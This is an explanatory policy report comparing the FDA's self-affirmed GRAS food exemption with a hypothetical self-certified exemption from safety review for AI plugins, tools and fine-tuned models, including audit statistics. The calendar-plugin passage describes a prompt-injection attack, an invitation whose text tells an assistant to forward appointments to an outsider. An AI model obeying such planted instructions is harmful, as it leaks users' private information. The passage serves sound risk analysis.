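# Could AI components be exempted from safety review by self-certified expert consensus?

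## How the food exemption works

In the United States, a company normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it adds a new substance to food. Since 1958, the law has exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe. A company may decide for itself, without telling the FDA, that its ingredient qualifies. Could a similar exemption work for parts of AI systems, such as plugins, the software tools that AI agents use, and models that a developer has adapted by further training, or would it defeat the purpose of checking AI systems before release? The AI exemption is hypothetical, and whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on the details of the food exemption.

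### The 1958 amendment

The exemption comes from the Food Additives Amendment, which Congress passed in 1958 with the food industry's support, amid public concern about the growing use of chemicals in food. Soroudi's *Government Repudiation of Americans’ Safety*, a law journal article critical of the present system, says the amendment reversed the burden of proof. An additive had counted as safe unless the FDA produced evidence against it, but under the amendment it counted as unsafe unless its manufacturer demonstrated its safety or an exemption applied.

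To show that a substance is safe for a particular use, a manufacturer sends the FDA a food additive petition with the data it has collected on that use. The public may comment, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group (CSPI, 2024). If the data satisfy the FDA, it issues a regulation that sets the conditions of safe use.

The exemption is part of the legal definition of "food additive". The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), the final rule that governs the system today, explains the definition in two steps. The first includes any substance whose intended use will foreseeably make it a component of food or affect the food's characteristics. The second excludes any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe under the conditions of its intended use. A "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) substance is therefore not legally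 a food additive and does not require approval. Vinegar, vegetable oil, baking powder and many spices, gums and preservatives are sold on this basis.

Colorings have no GRAS exemption because the separate statutory definition of a color additive lacks the clause about general recognition, according to the FDA's industry guidance *Frequently Asked Questions About GRAS* (2016). Congress did not settle whether a company that relies on the exemption must tell anyone. According to Soroudi, the FDA long held that the statute gave it no authority to demand a report.

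### Safety, and agreement about safety

The FDA defines "safe" the same way for an additive and a GRAS substance: competent scientists must have a "reasonable certainty" that the intended use will do no harm. Congress accepted that nobody could prove safety with absolute certainty. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) lists what an evaluator must consider: the probable exposure, the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, and an adequate margin of safety.

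The default safety margin for food additives, which appears alongside *Eligibility for classification as generally recognized as safe (GRAS)* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, is 100 to 1. Unless someone submits evidence for a different factor, the FDA will allow people at most one hundredth of the largest amount that did not harm laboratory animals. For example, if the largest harmless dose in rats was 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams a day for someone weighing 60 kilograms.

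A GRAS use of a substance requires both evidence of safety and general knowledge and acceptance of that evidence. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997), the proposal that led to the current rule, calls these the "technical element" and the "common knowledge element". A food additive needs only the technical element. Where a GRAS claim relies on science, the evidence must match in quantity and quality what the FDA would require for an additive. On paper, therefore, the exemption does not lower the standard of safety, but adds a second condition that a use must meet to avoid review.

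If people commonly ate a substance before January 1, 1958, a company may rely on that experience instead of scientific studies. The company must show a substantial history of consumption by a significant number of consumers. An ingredient without such a history can qualify only through scientific studies.

General recognition itself has two requirements. The data must be generally available, which ordinarily means published in a peer-reviewed journal, and there must be a basis for concluding that qualified experts agree on what the data show. Publication may not establish that agreement, for example when a published study raises a safety question that needs more data. The FDA has looked for agreement in review articles and textbooks, the opinions of specially convened panels, and the recommendations of bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Experts need not be unanimous, but courts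 have held that a severe conflict among them rules out general recognition. Whoever claims the exemption bears the burden of proof.

A case from the 1997 proposal shows that a substance can meet one of the two elements without the other. Companies had petitioned the FDA about lactase, an enzyme that reduces the lactose in milk, fixed to fibers of cellulose triacetate. The FDA agreed in 1984 that the enzyme was GRAS. The fibers could not be GRAS because the information that established their safety was not generally available, so the FDA approved them in 1994 through a food additive regulation instead.

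The same reasoning applies to trade secrets. Unpublished data may corroborate a GRAS conclusion, but the FDA holds that there is no basis for the conclusion if experts would need confidential information to reach it. This requirement makes the exemption more than a waiver. A company that petitions for approval can keep its data private because FDA scientists will examine them. When a company uses the exemption instead, the wider community of experts is supposed to take the FDA scientists' place, which it can do only if it can see the evidence. Even then, the substitution is imperfect, because a toxicologist who reads a published study learns what the substance did to rats but not which company has since relied on the study, for which food, or at what dose.

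### The status belongs to a use

Under the statute, GRAS status applies to a particular use of a substance rather than to the substance itself. The standard example is caffeine, which the FDA lists as GRAS in cola-type drinks at up to 0.02 percent. Experts had published concerns about combining caffeine with alcohol, and in 2010 the FDA warned four companies that the caffeine they added to alcoholic drinks was an unsafe food additive. The companies stopped distributing the products.

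An ingredient's safety also depends on which people or animals eat it. Newborns may live on formula alone, so an ingredient that suits the general diet may need separate consideration in formula. In animal feed, a substance that is safe for one species may harm another. A company that uses an ingredient in a new kind of food, or raises its level, cannot assume that the earlier safety conclusion still applies.

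### Self-affirmation, step by step

A company's own conclusion that a use is GRAS is usually called self-affirmation. The regulations prescribe a format only for conclusions that a company sends to the FDA, but the same criteria apply to those it doesn't send. The best guide to what a proper dossier contains is therefore the format for notices, given in *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS) Notice* (2026) in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code.

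The company first describes the substance's chemical makeup, source and method of manufacture, any known toxicants in the source, and the specifications that a food-grade batch must meet.

It then estimates dietary exposure, which has to cover the intended use and every other source in the diet, along with any by-products, contaminants or reaction products. The simplest estimate multiplies the level of the substance in each food by the amount of that food people eat, then adds up the results. Suppose the substance with the 300-milligram ceiling goes into cereal bars at 1 gram per kilogram. Someone who eats 200 grams of bars a day takes in 200 milligrams from them, and perhaps 50 more from foods in which the substance occurs naturally, for a total of 250. If another company has put the same substance into a soft drink that supplies 100 milligrams a day, the total rises to 350, which is over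 the ceiling. The first company is supposed to count the soft drink, but it can hardly do so if the second company told nobody. The FDA gave better awareness of cumulative exposure as a reason for wanting notices.

The company also needs evidence of safety, and how much depends on the exposure and on the properties of the substance. In the dossier, it must explain why the evidence establishes safety and, separately, why the public part of that evidence supports general recognition among experts. It must also discuss any findings that appear to conflict with these conclusions. If the company files a notice, a responsible official or agent must certify that the notice is balanced and includes the unfavorable information known to the company. A company that files no notice doesn't make this certification, and outsiders have no routine way to learn whether it has been equally candid in its own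 records.

Many companies then convene a GRAS panel, a small group of experts who give an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, although the law does not require one. Matouskova and colleagues examined 403 notices that the FDA filed and completed between 2015 and 2020 and found that companies had used a panel for 57 percent of them, with an average of 3.2 members. For the rest, the company relied on its own employees or those of a hired consultant. The panel is supposed to represent the larger scientific community, but the company or its consultant usually selects and pays the members, which creates conflicts of interest. The FDA limits what a panel's opinion can prove. If a published opinion only reports that a study found no adverse effects, the study itself still does not legally count as available. The opinion of scientists who lack the relevant expertise is not evidence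 of general acceptance.

Once the dossier is finished, the company may start selling without telling anyone. *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Manatt, reports an FDA estimate that at least 1,000 substances are in use without the agency having been notified. The FDA strongly encourages companies to send it a GRAS notice, but a company that does so may start selling before the agency answers.

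Self-affirmation confers no legal right. A use is GRAS, in the words of the FDA's guidance, "because of widespread knowledge among the community of qualified experts", and neither a company's file nor a government list can make it so. If the company is wrong, it has been selling an unapproved additive, and the FDA can act to stop distribution of the food. The company therefore acts at its own risk, which is a fair defense of the system, but the size of that risk depends on whether the FDA finds out. In the 2016 rule, the FDA conceded in discussing energy drinks that it must react to new uses after they emerge if it wasn't involved earlier, and that it can then be hard to work out how much people are consuming and whether the use is safe and lawful.

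### The three replies to a notice

If a company does send a notice, the FDA first decides whether to file it for evaluation. Once it files the notice, the agency has 180 days to respond with one of three letters, and can take another 90 if needed. During the review, it often asks the company about manufacturing, exposure or toxicity testing.

In a no-questions letter, the FDA tells the company that it has no questions at this time about the company's GRAS conclusion. The standard text adds that the agency has not made its own determination of GRAS status and that the company remains responsible for safety. The letter is commercially useful because some firms prefer to know before they sell that the FDA has looked and raised no problem, but it is not an approval. The FDA said in 1997 that it would ask whether a notice gave a sufficient basis for the conclusion, and that it did not intend to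 conduct its own detailed evaluation of the underlying data.

In an insufficient-basis letter, the FDA tells the company that its notice does not support its conclusion, either because data are missing or because the available data raise questions about safety. Even this letter does not ban the substance. Soroudi notes that the FDA advises the company to consider carefully whether marketing the substance would be lawful. The agency would have to take enforcement action to force the product off the market.

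The last possibility is a cease-to-evaluate letter, which the FDA sends when the company has asked it to stop its review. A company that does not want to answer the agency's questions can make this request at any time before the FDA responds, and may file again later. The request does not affect the company's self-affirmation, and according to Matouskova and colleagues, the company can still sell the product without prejudice.

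These withdrawals are far more common than refusals. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, counted 1,099 notices that the FDA had closed by April 2024. The FDA had sent no-questions letters for 890, ended its evaluation at the company's request for 192, and found no basis for GRAS status in 17. A public inventory lists every notice filed since 1998, whatever the outcome (FDA, *About the GRAS Notification Program*, 2016), but for a long time readers could not tell from it why a company had withdrawn. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2016) reported that under the 2016 rule, cease-to-evaluate letters would become public and discuss the substantive reasons. EDF says the detailed exchanges behind those letters are available only through a freedom of information request.

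### From salt and vinegar to new chemicals

Soon after the amendment passed, the FDA published a list of common substances it regarded as GRAS for stated purposes, and admitted that it would be impractical to list them all. Manufacturers decided for themselves whether other substances were GRAS, though many first wrote to the agency for an informal opinion. The opinion letters were quick and convenient, but they did not bind the FDA, and often only the company that had asked saw them. The FDA revoked them in 1970.

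By then the FDA had removed cyclamate sweeteners from its list over evidence of tumors in rats, and President Nixon had ordered a review of GRAS substances. That review led to a more formal procedure, which from 1972 allowed a company to petition the FDA to affirm that a use was GRAS. Petitioning was voluntary, and it was slow because each petition required the FDA to make a regulation. The agency had to publish a notice, invite comments, review all the data, and publish a detailed explanation of why the use was generally recognized as safe and not merely safe. The FDA's *Summary* (2016), which covers the economics of the later rule, describes the process as a disincentive to take part.

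In April 1997 the agency proposed to replace these petitions with the GRAS notice. A notice was simpler to write, and the FDA hoped that this would encourage more companies to come forward. It also wanted to free staff for additive petitions and for questions that mattered more to public health. Companies could already decide for themselves before 1997, although critics sometimes date that power to the proposal. The FDA described the change as legally neutral because a manufacturer could market a substance without informing it under either procedure. But the change did remove the one voluntary route in which the FDA examined the evidence in full and issued its own conclusion.

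The FDA began accepting notices under the proposal at once, as a pilot, and had filed 614 for human food by the end of 2015. The agency took nineteen years to finish the rule, publishing it in August 2016 after a lawsuit over its reliance on an unfinished proposal. Covington's *FDA Issues a Final Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), a law firm's summary, concluded that the rule mostly codified the status quo. The rule clarified the criteria, set the seven-part format and the deadlines, and left notice voluntary.

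The food exemption is associated with ingredients like salt and vinegar, but its wording also covers new chemicals. From the beginning, a substance with no history in food could qualify through scientific procedures, as long as experts generally recognized it as safe. The only barrier to a new molecule was that general recognition takes time to form, and the company judged whether it had formed. Congress may well have expected a narrower use. Soroudi writes that it had long-used traditional ingredients in mind, and by Manatt's account the FDA now says much the same. The FDA has occasionally tried to limit the exemption by warning companies against using it for whole categories of substances. In 2014 it said that food uses of nanotechnology raised enough open questions, about safety and about whether experts agreed on safety, that they probably called for formal review.

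### The case for having an exemption

The original argument for the exemption is strong but limited. Congress wanted proof of safety before sale, but a rule that treated every substance in food as an additive would have put flour and vinegar through the same review as a newly synthesized preservative. Reviewers would have spent their time confirming what all qualified experts already knew. Soroudi reports that supporters also say the exemption speeds innovation and lets an agency with limited resources focus on newer substances, which carry more unknowns. In 2016, the FDA could also point to notices for ingredients with public health benefits, including antimicrobials and substances that would reduce the salt in food.

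All of this depends on the exempted substances being familiar. A company's judgment that vinegar is safe adds nothing to what is already known, so it hardly matters who makes that judgment. But when an ingredient is new, the company's judgment is the only safeguard, and the exemption saves reviewers' time by leaving unexamined exactly the kind of substance that supporters want them free to examine. Supporters answer that published evidence and expert agreement take the place of familiarity, but that depends on how honestly and competently the company decides whether experts agree.

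An agency can decline to review a substance and still ask to be told that it is in the food supply. The cost of notice seems modest. The FDA estimated that the voluntary notice procedure costs between $0.1 million and $0.5 million a year in total, though compulsory notice would cost more because it would cover many more companies. The rule that the agency proposed in August 2026 would make notice mandatory but, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026), would not establish premarket approval. Until a final rule takes effect, a company that considers its ingredient GRAS may still sell it without notifying the FDA.

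## What AI components would be exempted from

As of December 2026, the United States has no general safety review for AI from which components could be exempted. Outside fields such as medical devices and aviation, no federal law requires developers to obtain approval before releasing an AI model or a plugin for one. The closest equivalent is a voluntary arrangement for a few of the most capable models. A component exemption therefore has to be judged against a review that Congress might create. The voluntary arrangement and the pending bills give some idea of what that review would look like.

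### The voluntary review

President Trump created the arrangement through Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Federal testing had begun to grow a month earlier, when the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This window closes when the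 first of these partners gets the model, which may be well before the public does. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

A developer may also decline the review. The order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

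The administration finalized the detailed framework in August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported, but did not publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from unnamed people familiar with White House meetings. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) cited them as saying that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It excludes open models, and many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

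The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis of the scheme, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished at the start of November.

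None of this applies to most AI components. A plugin is not a model, and a model that a small company has adapted to answer customers' questions is unlikely to be state of the art or a threat to national security. The federal test covers only part of what a component's maker would want to know even about the base model, the general-purpose model on which the component depends. A good result would indicate how much help the model could give a hacker, but it would not provide alignment assurance, meaning evidence that the system will behave as its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested.

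In food law, general recognition of safety must rest on evidence that the wider community of experts can see. A classified test could not meet that condition, and Gizmodo reported in June that officials had told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing its reports. If an exemption for AI components used the food standard, a maker could not cite the government's unpublished examination of the base model as evidence of safety, however thorough it was.

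The government has once gone much further than the voluntary arrangement, but only after a release. Axios' June *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials failed that month to persuade the AI developer Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, and that the Commerce Department then sent a letter requiring a license for their export or transfer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes Anthropic's account, in which the order suspended access for anyone who was not a US national and the company disabled both models to comply. The episode is more like the FDA's power to stop distribution of an unlawful additive than like approval.

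### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would not create premarket approval either. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its capabilities, restrictions and risks before or when deploying it. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, according to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

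The bill comes close to addressing components in its rules on changes to a model after release. It requires a new report for a "substantial modification", which is a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as a new feature or fine-tuning capability, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it does.) The developer would decide, through its own process, whether a change qualifies.

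This somewhat resembles self-affirmation, but with more supervision than the food exemption has. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the criteria for substantial modifications. Large developers would have to publish the process they use and pay for a yearly audit by a firm in which they have no financial interest. An independent company that makes a plugin would have no comparable duties, because it has not trained a frontier model. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

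A Senate proposal might go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators want the government to be able to block the release of models it judges unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The proposal would apply only to the most capable models, and as of mid-September the negotiators had published no text. A power to block lets a model go on sale unless the government acts in time, whereas a duty to obtain approval keeps it off the market until the government has acted.

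### An FDA for AI

Some people have argued for years for the stronger idea that a developer should have to prove a model safe before selling it. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, supported the idea, comparing AI models to drugs that go through the FDA. The order that followed a few weeks later ruled out such a requirement.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had worked out the comparison in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed that regulators examine foundation models (called base models here) at set points before and after they reach the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme that would apply only to the largest projects. Developers would need one approval to begin a large training run and another to deploy the resulting model. Salvador lists practical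 obstacles, including how to filter out safe models before they enter the process and how to keep the regulatory burden down. An exemption like the one for food could address both.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as required experiments and a government license that depends on the results, and argue that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly. A drug is a definite chemical that one company makes. With AI, the regulated product is harder to define, several parties contribute to it over its life, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some possible harms. Components make the first two difficulties worse. If one company trains the base model, a second fine-tunes it and a third supplies a tool, it isn't obvious which of them has a product to submit.

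The most common objection to requiring approval is that delays also harm people. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated that the flow of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after Congress tightened drug approval in 1962. Other economists have disputed how much of that fall the law caused, but officials plausibly have a reason to be too slow. They can expect blame from identifiable victims if they approve a dangerous product, but they seldom hear from the people a delayed product would have helped.

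The strength of the objection depends on how large the harm and the benefit are. Suppose an AI system for hospitals would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and review delays it by six months. About 500 people would die because of the delay. If review stops one seriously harmful system in every hundred, and the other ninety-nine are all as useful as this one, it has to prevent roughly 50,000 deaths each time it stops a harmful system to make up for the delays. Supporters of approval for frontier models think harms on that scale are possible, but hardly anyone thinks a calendar plugin could cause them. The argument from delay is therefore strongest for components, although delaying a component usually withholds little benefit.

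The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, argues instead in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA-style review suits applications better than base models. One good reason to agree is that the FDA asks whether a product is safe for an intended use, and a general-purpose model has no particular use to test it against. A model fine-tuned to answer questions about refunds does have one. If AI Now is right, exempting components could remove from review the products that reviewers are best able to judge.

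### The exemption as a rule

The component exemption examined here would apply if Congress required approval before anyone could release an AI system or component. It would copy the food exemption as closely as the subject allows. No legislature has proposed it in this form. It might read as follows.

1. A component needs no premarket review for a stated use if qualified experts generally recognize that use as safe.
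2. The stated use specifies the version of the component, the base model, the data and actions within the component's reach, and the intended users.
3. A use is safe if competent experts are reasonably certain that neither the component nor its effect on the rest of the system will cause harm.
4. General recognition requires publicly available evidence, of the quantity and quality that a reviewer would demand, and broad agreement among qualified experts on what that evidence shows.
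5. The maker decides whether a use meets these conditions and need not inform the regulator. If the regulator later disagrees, the maker bears the burden of proof.

The second clause limits the exemption to particular uses, as the type of food and the permitted level do for an ingredient. Caffeine may be GRAS in cola and unlawful in an alcoholic drink, and a component might likewise be safe with one base model and unsafe with another. A maker who wanted to support a new base model, or let the component send messages it could previously only draft, would need a new conclusion.

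Cumulative exposure is harder to translate to AI components. The amounts of a substance in different foods can be added up and compared with a ceiling, but the effects of AI components do not add up this way. A tool that reads private files and a tool that posts to the internet may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can publish the files. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. No maker could test them all, and testing is even harder if other makers have told nobody what they sell.

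The phrase "qualified experts" also fits food more easily than AI. Toxicology is an old profession with textbooks, degrees and standard animal tests. An expert on AI components might be a security engineer, a researcher who studies how training changes a model's behavior, or a specialist in the field where people will use the component. The rule as written would let the maker decide which of them to ask.

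The food exemption also accepts common use before 1958 in place of scientific studies. The AI rule omits this route because developers replace base models within months, so a long record of safe use would often concern a system that is no longer on sale. A defender of this route could fairly reply that AI products can generate detailed logs, which are better evidence than the memory of what people ate before 1958. The maker could use such logs under the fourth clause if it published enough of them for other experts to check.

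### Three components

The first example is a small software firm that fine-tunes a base model on 20,000 past conversations between an online shoe shop and its customers, so that the model can answer questions about orders and returns. It produces only text, and a human employee issues any refund. The model's use is easy to state. As evidence, the firm could run the same tests before and after fine-tuning to check whether the answers are accurate and whether the model still refuses the dangerous requests that the base model refused.

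Publishing the training data would be awkward because the conversations contain customers' private details. As with trade secrets in food, the firm could use the unpublished data only to corroborate a conclusion that public evidence already supported. Its claim would depend on published studies of similar fine-tuned models, and on whether experts accept that a result for one dataset and base model applies to another. If they do, this model is a plausible candidate for the exemption. But if harmless-looking training data can weaken a model's safeguards in ways that are hard to predict, experts could infer little about this model from general knowledge of customer-service models.

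The second example is a calendar plugin, written by a single developer, that lets an AI assistant read a user's appointments, add new ones and send invitations. Calendar software has been used for decades, which seems to favor an exemption, but the assistant introduces a new risk because it reads text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could send the user an invitation whose description contains an instruction to the assistant, such as to forward next week's appointments to an outside address, and the assistant might follow it. The risk is small if the plugin only displays appointments, but if it can also send invitations, or is used alongside an e-mail tool, it could pass private information to the attacker. An honest maker could perhaps claim that the display-only use is generally recognized as safe, but would have no basis for claiming this about the uses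 that can send information out.

The last example is a tool that lets an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, run code on the user's computer. The agent can write a program, run it and use the output to decide what to do next. It can therefore do almost anything that software on that computer can do, including deleting files and contacting other machines. Experts probably could not be reasonably certain that such an open-ended use is safe for every base model.

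The maker could try to qualify by claiming the exemption only for analyzing spreadsheets in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the internet or to the user's other files. This restriction would be the counterpart of the caffeine limit for cola, and experts might well agree about it. But a user may be able to turn off the sandbox by changing a setting, which is easier than adding caffeine to a can of cola. The maker would have to consider that foreseeable change as part of the use, and under the fifth clause nobody else would routinely check whether it had.

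### The case for the exemption

The argument for exempting components from review starts with how many there are. Developers have published many thousands of plugins, tools and fine-tuned models, and they revise them constantly. Suppose developers released 50,000 components and significant updates a year, and each took one examiner a week to review. At 50 working weeks a year, the regulator would need 1,000 examiners for components alone. With fewer examiners, releases would have to wait in a queue, including urgent fixes. If the calendar plugin's developer found a way to block malicious invitations, users would have to keep the vulnerable version until a reviewer approved the new one.

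The cost would also fall unevenly. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford a dossier that costs $20,000 to prepare, but most volunteers and many small firms could not. The large companies could then supply the approved tools for their own models with less competition. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar allowance for size by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with billions of dollars in revenue.

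Most components are also probably low-risk, at least individually. The customer-service model can give a wrong answer about a return, which the shop can correct, and a calendar mistake usually means a missed meeting. Reviewing these products would leave examiners less time for code-running tools and the underlying base models. As with food, the exemption would not lower the safety standard on paper.

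These are good reasons to exempt some components from review, but weaker reasons to let makers decide privately which ones. A regulator could publish a list of exempt uses, as the FDA did soon after 1958, and exempt the display-only calendar plugin without relying on its developer's judgment. Defenders of self-certification can answer that any such list would be out of date within weeks, while a maker can assess a new use at once. That speed is a real advantage when products change so quickly, but it is worth having only if makers can distinguish the calendar plugin from the code-running tool reasonably well, and will submit the tool for review even though declaring it exempt would let them sell it the same day.

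## Audits and statistics on the food exemption

Food companies have been choosing between FDA review and their own judgment since 1958, which has left a long record of how they use that choice. Researchers have counted the safety conclusions that companies report to the FDA and identified who makes them. They have only rough estimates of how many conclusions go unreported, and almost no data on how often companies are wrong.

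### The 2010 audit

The broadest official study is *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO analyzed the GRAS notices that companies sent the FDA from 1998 through 2008, checked what had happened to 11 citizen petitions about GRAS substances, and interviewed officials, companies, consumer groups and scientists. It was auditing the FDA's procedures, not testing whether particular ingredients were safe.

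GAO counted 274 notices, or about 25 a year. It listed the number of unreported company conclusions as "unknown", and FDA officials could not estimate it either. One international food company told the auditors that it reached about five such conclusions a year, usually for new uses of substances that were already GRAS for other purposes. One company's answer cannot support a national estimate, but it suggests that many unreported conclusions may involve new uses of familiar substances rather than new chemicals. Such uses can still be harmful, as caffeine in alcoholic drinks shows.

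FDA officials told GAO that GRAS substances generally pose a low risk, that the law makes companies responsible for their own conclusions, and that the agency would act against any company whose conclusion was wrong. GAO replied that the FDA would struggle to do so. A processed food may contain many ingredients, and reports of bad reactions seldom point to one of them. Investigators are even less likely to find the cause if they don't know that the substance is in the food.

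In 1997 the FDA announced that it would randomly audit the files in which companies keep their evidence. By 2010 it had not done any of these audits. Officials explained that they asked for more documents when they thought they needed them, which is possible only when a company has made itself known to the agency.

The audit also contains some support for the exemption. The FDA met its 180-day target for 79 percent of the notices it received from 1998 through 2004, but only 44 percent of those from the next four years. Officials blamed tight budgets, other demands on staff and the loss of key people. The FDA was late with most of the few dozen notices it received each year in those later years, so it could hardly have fully reviewed every new use of every ingredient.

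GAO recommended that the FDA obtain basic information about every GRAS conclusion, limit conflicts of interest, monitor companies' conclusions through random audits or other means, finish the 1997 rule, recheck older substances systematically, and address engineered nanomaterials. The FDA agreed with most of this but objected to collecting only basic information. It said that a public list of self-affirmed substances might lead people to think the agency had validated them, and that it could oversee safety better if companies had to submit their evidence before selling. GAO thought a disclaimer would prevent the misunderstanding.

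By July 2026, GAO had closed four of the recommendations as implemented, leaving open the ones on basic information and on rechecking older substances. But *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020), a review in a food science journal, concluded that the FDA had addressed only a few of the criticisms. The two assessments differ partly because GAO accepts modest steps. For instance, it closed the recommendation on monitoring after the FDA published guidance on how companies should document their conclusions. Companies can ignore that guidance, and nobody at the FDA will know unless someone asks for the file.

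### Estimates of what companies do not report

Nearly everyone who writes about unreported substances cites an estimate of 1,000, which comes from a 2011 paper by Thomas Neltner, a food additives specialist who worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, and several colleagues. They based it on interviews with people in the food industry and a review of public notices and reports, according to the economic analysis that the FDA published with its proposed notice rule in August 2026. The estimate covers substances in use in January 2011, including those in packaging, but excludes ingredients that were common in food before 1958 and flavors that the industry's trade association had assessed.

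The estimate of unreported substances was an informed guess, not a count. FoodNavigator's *Self-affirmed GRAS under fire again* (2012) quotes Neltner as saying he thought nobody had tried to calculate the number before. He estimated that these substances made up about one in ten of all chemicals added to food.

The FDA has since given the guess more weight than the method behind it justifies. Its 2026 analysis treats 1,000 unreported substances as a minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000, and uses the midpoint of 2,000 for its main calculations. The FDA offers no new survey to support the higher figures and asks the public for better information. Companies had filed 1,309 notices by March 2025. If each notice covered one substance and another 2,000 substances were in use without notice, the FDA would have been told about 40 percent of the total. The share would be 57 percent with 1,000 unreported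 substances and 30 percent with 3,000. The agency therefore can't say whether it knows about most of the substances that companies have declared GRAS since 1998.

Two advocacy groups have tried to identify specific substances that companies had not reported to the FDA. In 2014, the Natural Resources Defense Council searched public records, company websites and trade journals, and identified 275 chemicals that 56 companies appeared to be selling for use in food without notifying the agency.

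The Environmental Working Group (EWG) used a similar method in *Secret GRAS*, published in March 2026. It collected press releases and trade announcements of "self-affirmed" status, added entries from a consulting firm's database, and removed any substance it found in the FDA's inventory or GRAS regulations. This left 111 substances. EWG then searched a federal database of food labels and found 49 of the names in ingredient lists.

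These lists prove that the practice is real and fairly common, but they cannot confirm the estimate of 1,000 because they include only companies that advertised what they had done. A firm that makes an ingredient for its own products has little reason to issue a press release. EWG's label search, by contrast, can overcount. For some ingredients, one manufacturer had notified the FDA and another had not, and the label does not show whose version is in the food. EWG also cautions that a substance on its list is not necessarily harmful.

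EWG's most serious finding is that companies rarely cited published, peer-reviewed studies or any other public documents in support of the 111 substances. A company that cannot point to public evidence does not qualify for the exemption, however safe its product may be. EWG does not report how many companies lacked such evidence, and some may have good published studies that they did not mention in their marketing announcements. Still, an outside toxicologist trying to check a company's safety conclusion would often not have known what evidence it was based on.

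### The 99 percent figure

Critics often say that industry, not the FDA, has cleared nearly 99 percent of new food chemicals since 2000. The figure comes from an analysis by EWG (2022) of the two ways to bring a substance to the FDA's attention. From 2000 to 2021, companies filed food additive petitions for 10 new substances and first-time GRAS notices for 756, so notices made up 98.7 percent of the total. In EWG's 2026 update, which runs through 2024, the totals are 863 notices and still 10 petitions.

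Companies filed notices for all 756 substances, so the FDA could examine each company's case and raise questions. EWG's *Almost all new food chemicals greenlighted by industry, not the FDA* (2025) goes too far when it describes the 99 percent as having entered the market "without federal safety review", because the FDA does review notices, though less thoroughly than petitions. The substances that had no federal review are the ones companies never reported, and EWG had to leave those out of its calculation because nobody can count them.

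The 756 substances may not all have been added to the food supply. EWG counted notices regardless of the FDA's response, including some that companies withdrew, and a company may file a notice and never sell the ingredient. Of the ten petitions in the comparison, companies had withdrawn three, and a fourth was still awaiting a decision.

Even with these corrections, the figure shows that companies bringing a new substance to the FDA almost always claim general recognition, which Congress intended as an exception to the rule of approval. They claim it less often for new or modified uses of existing chemicals. EWG found 42 petitions and 195 notices for such uses, so companies sought approval in about 18 percent of cases.

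General recognition takes time to form, so it would be surprising if it already existed for all but ten of 766 new substances. The 99 percent figure would be unobjectionable if all the substances it counts met the legal test, and in principle they might have. A simpler explanation is that a notice is quicker and easier than a petition, and companies decide for themselves whether they are entitled to use one.

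### Withdrawn notices

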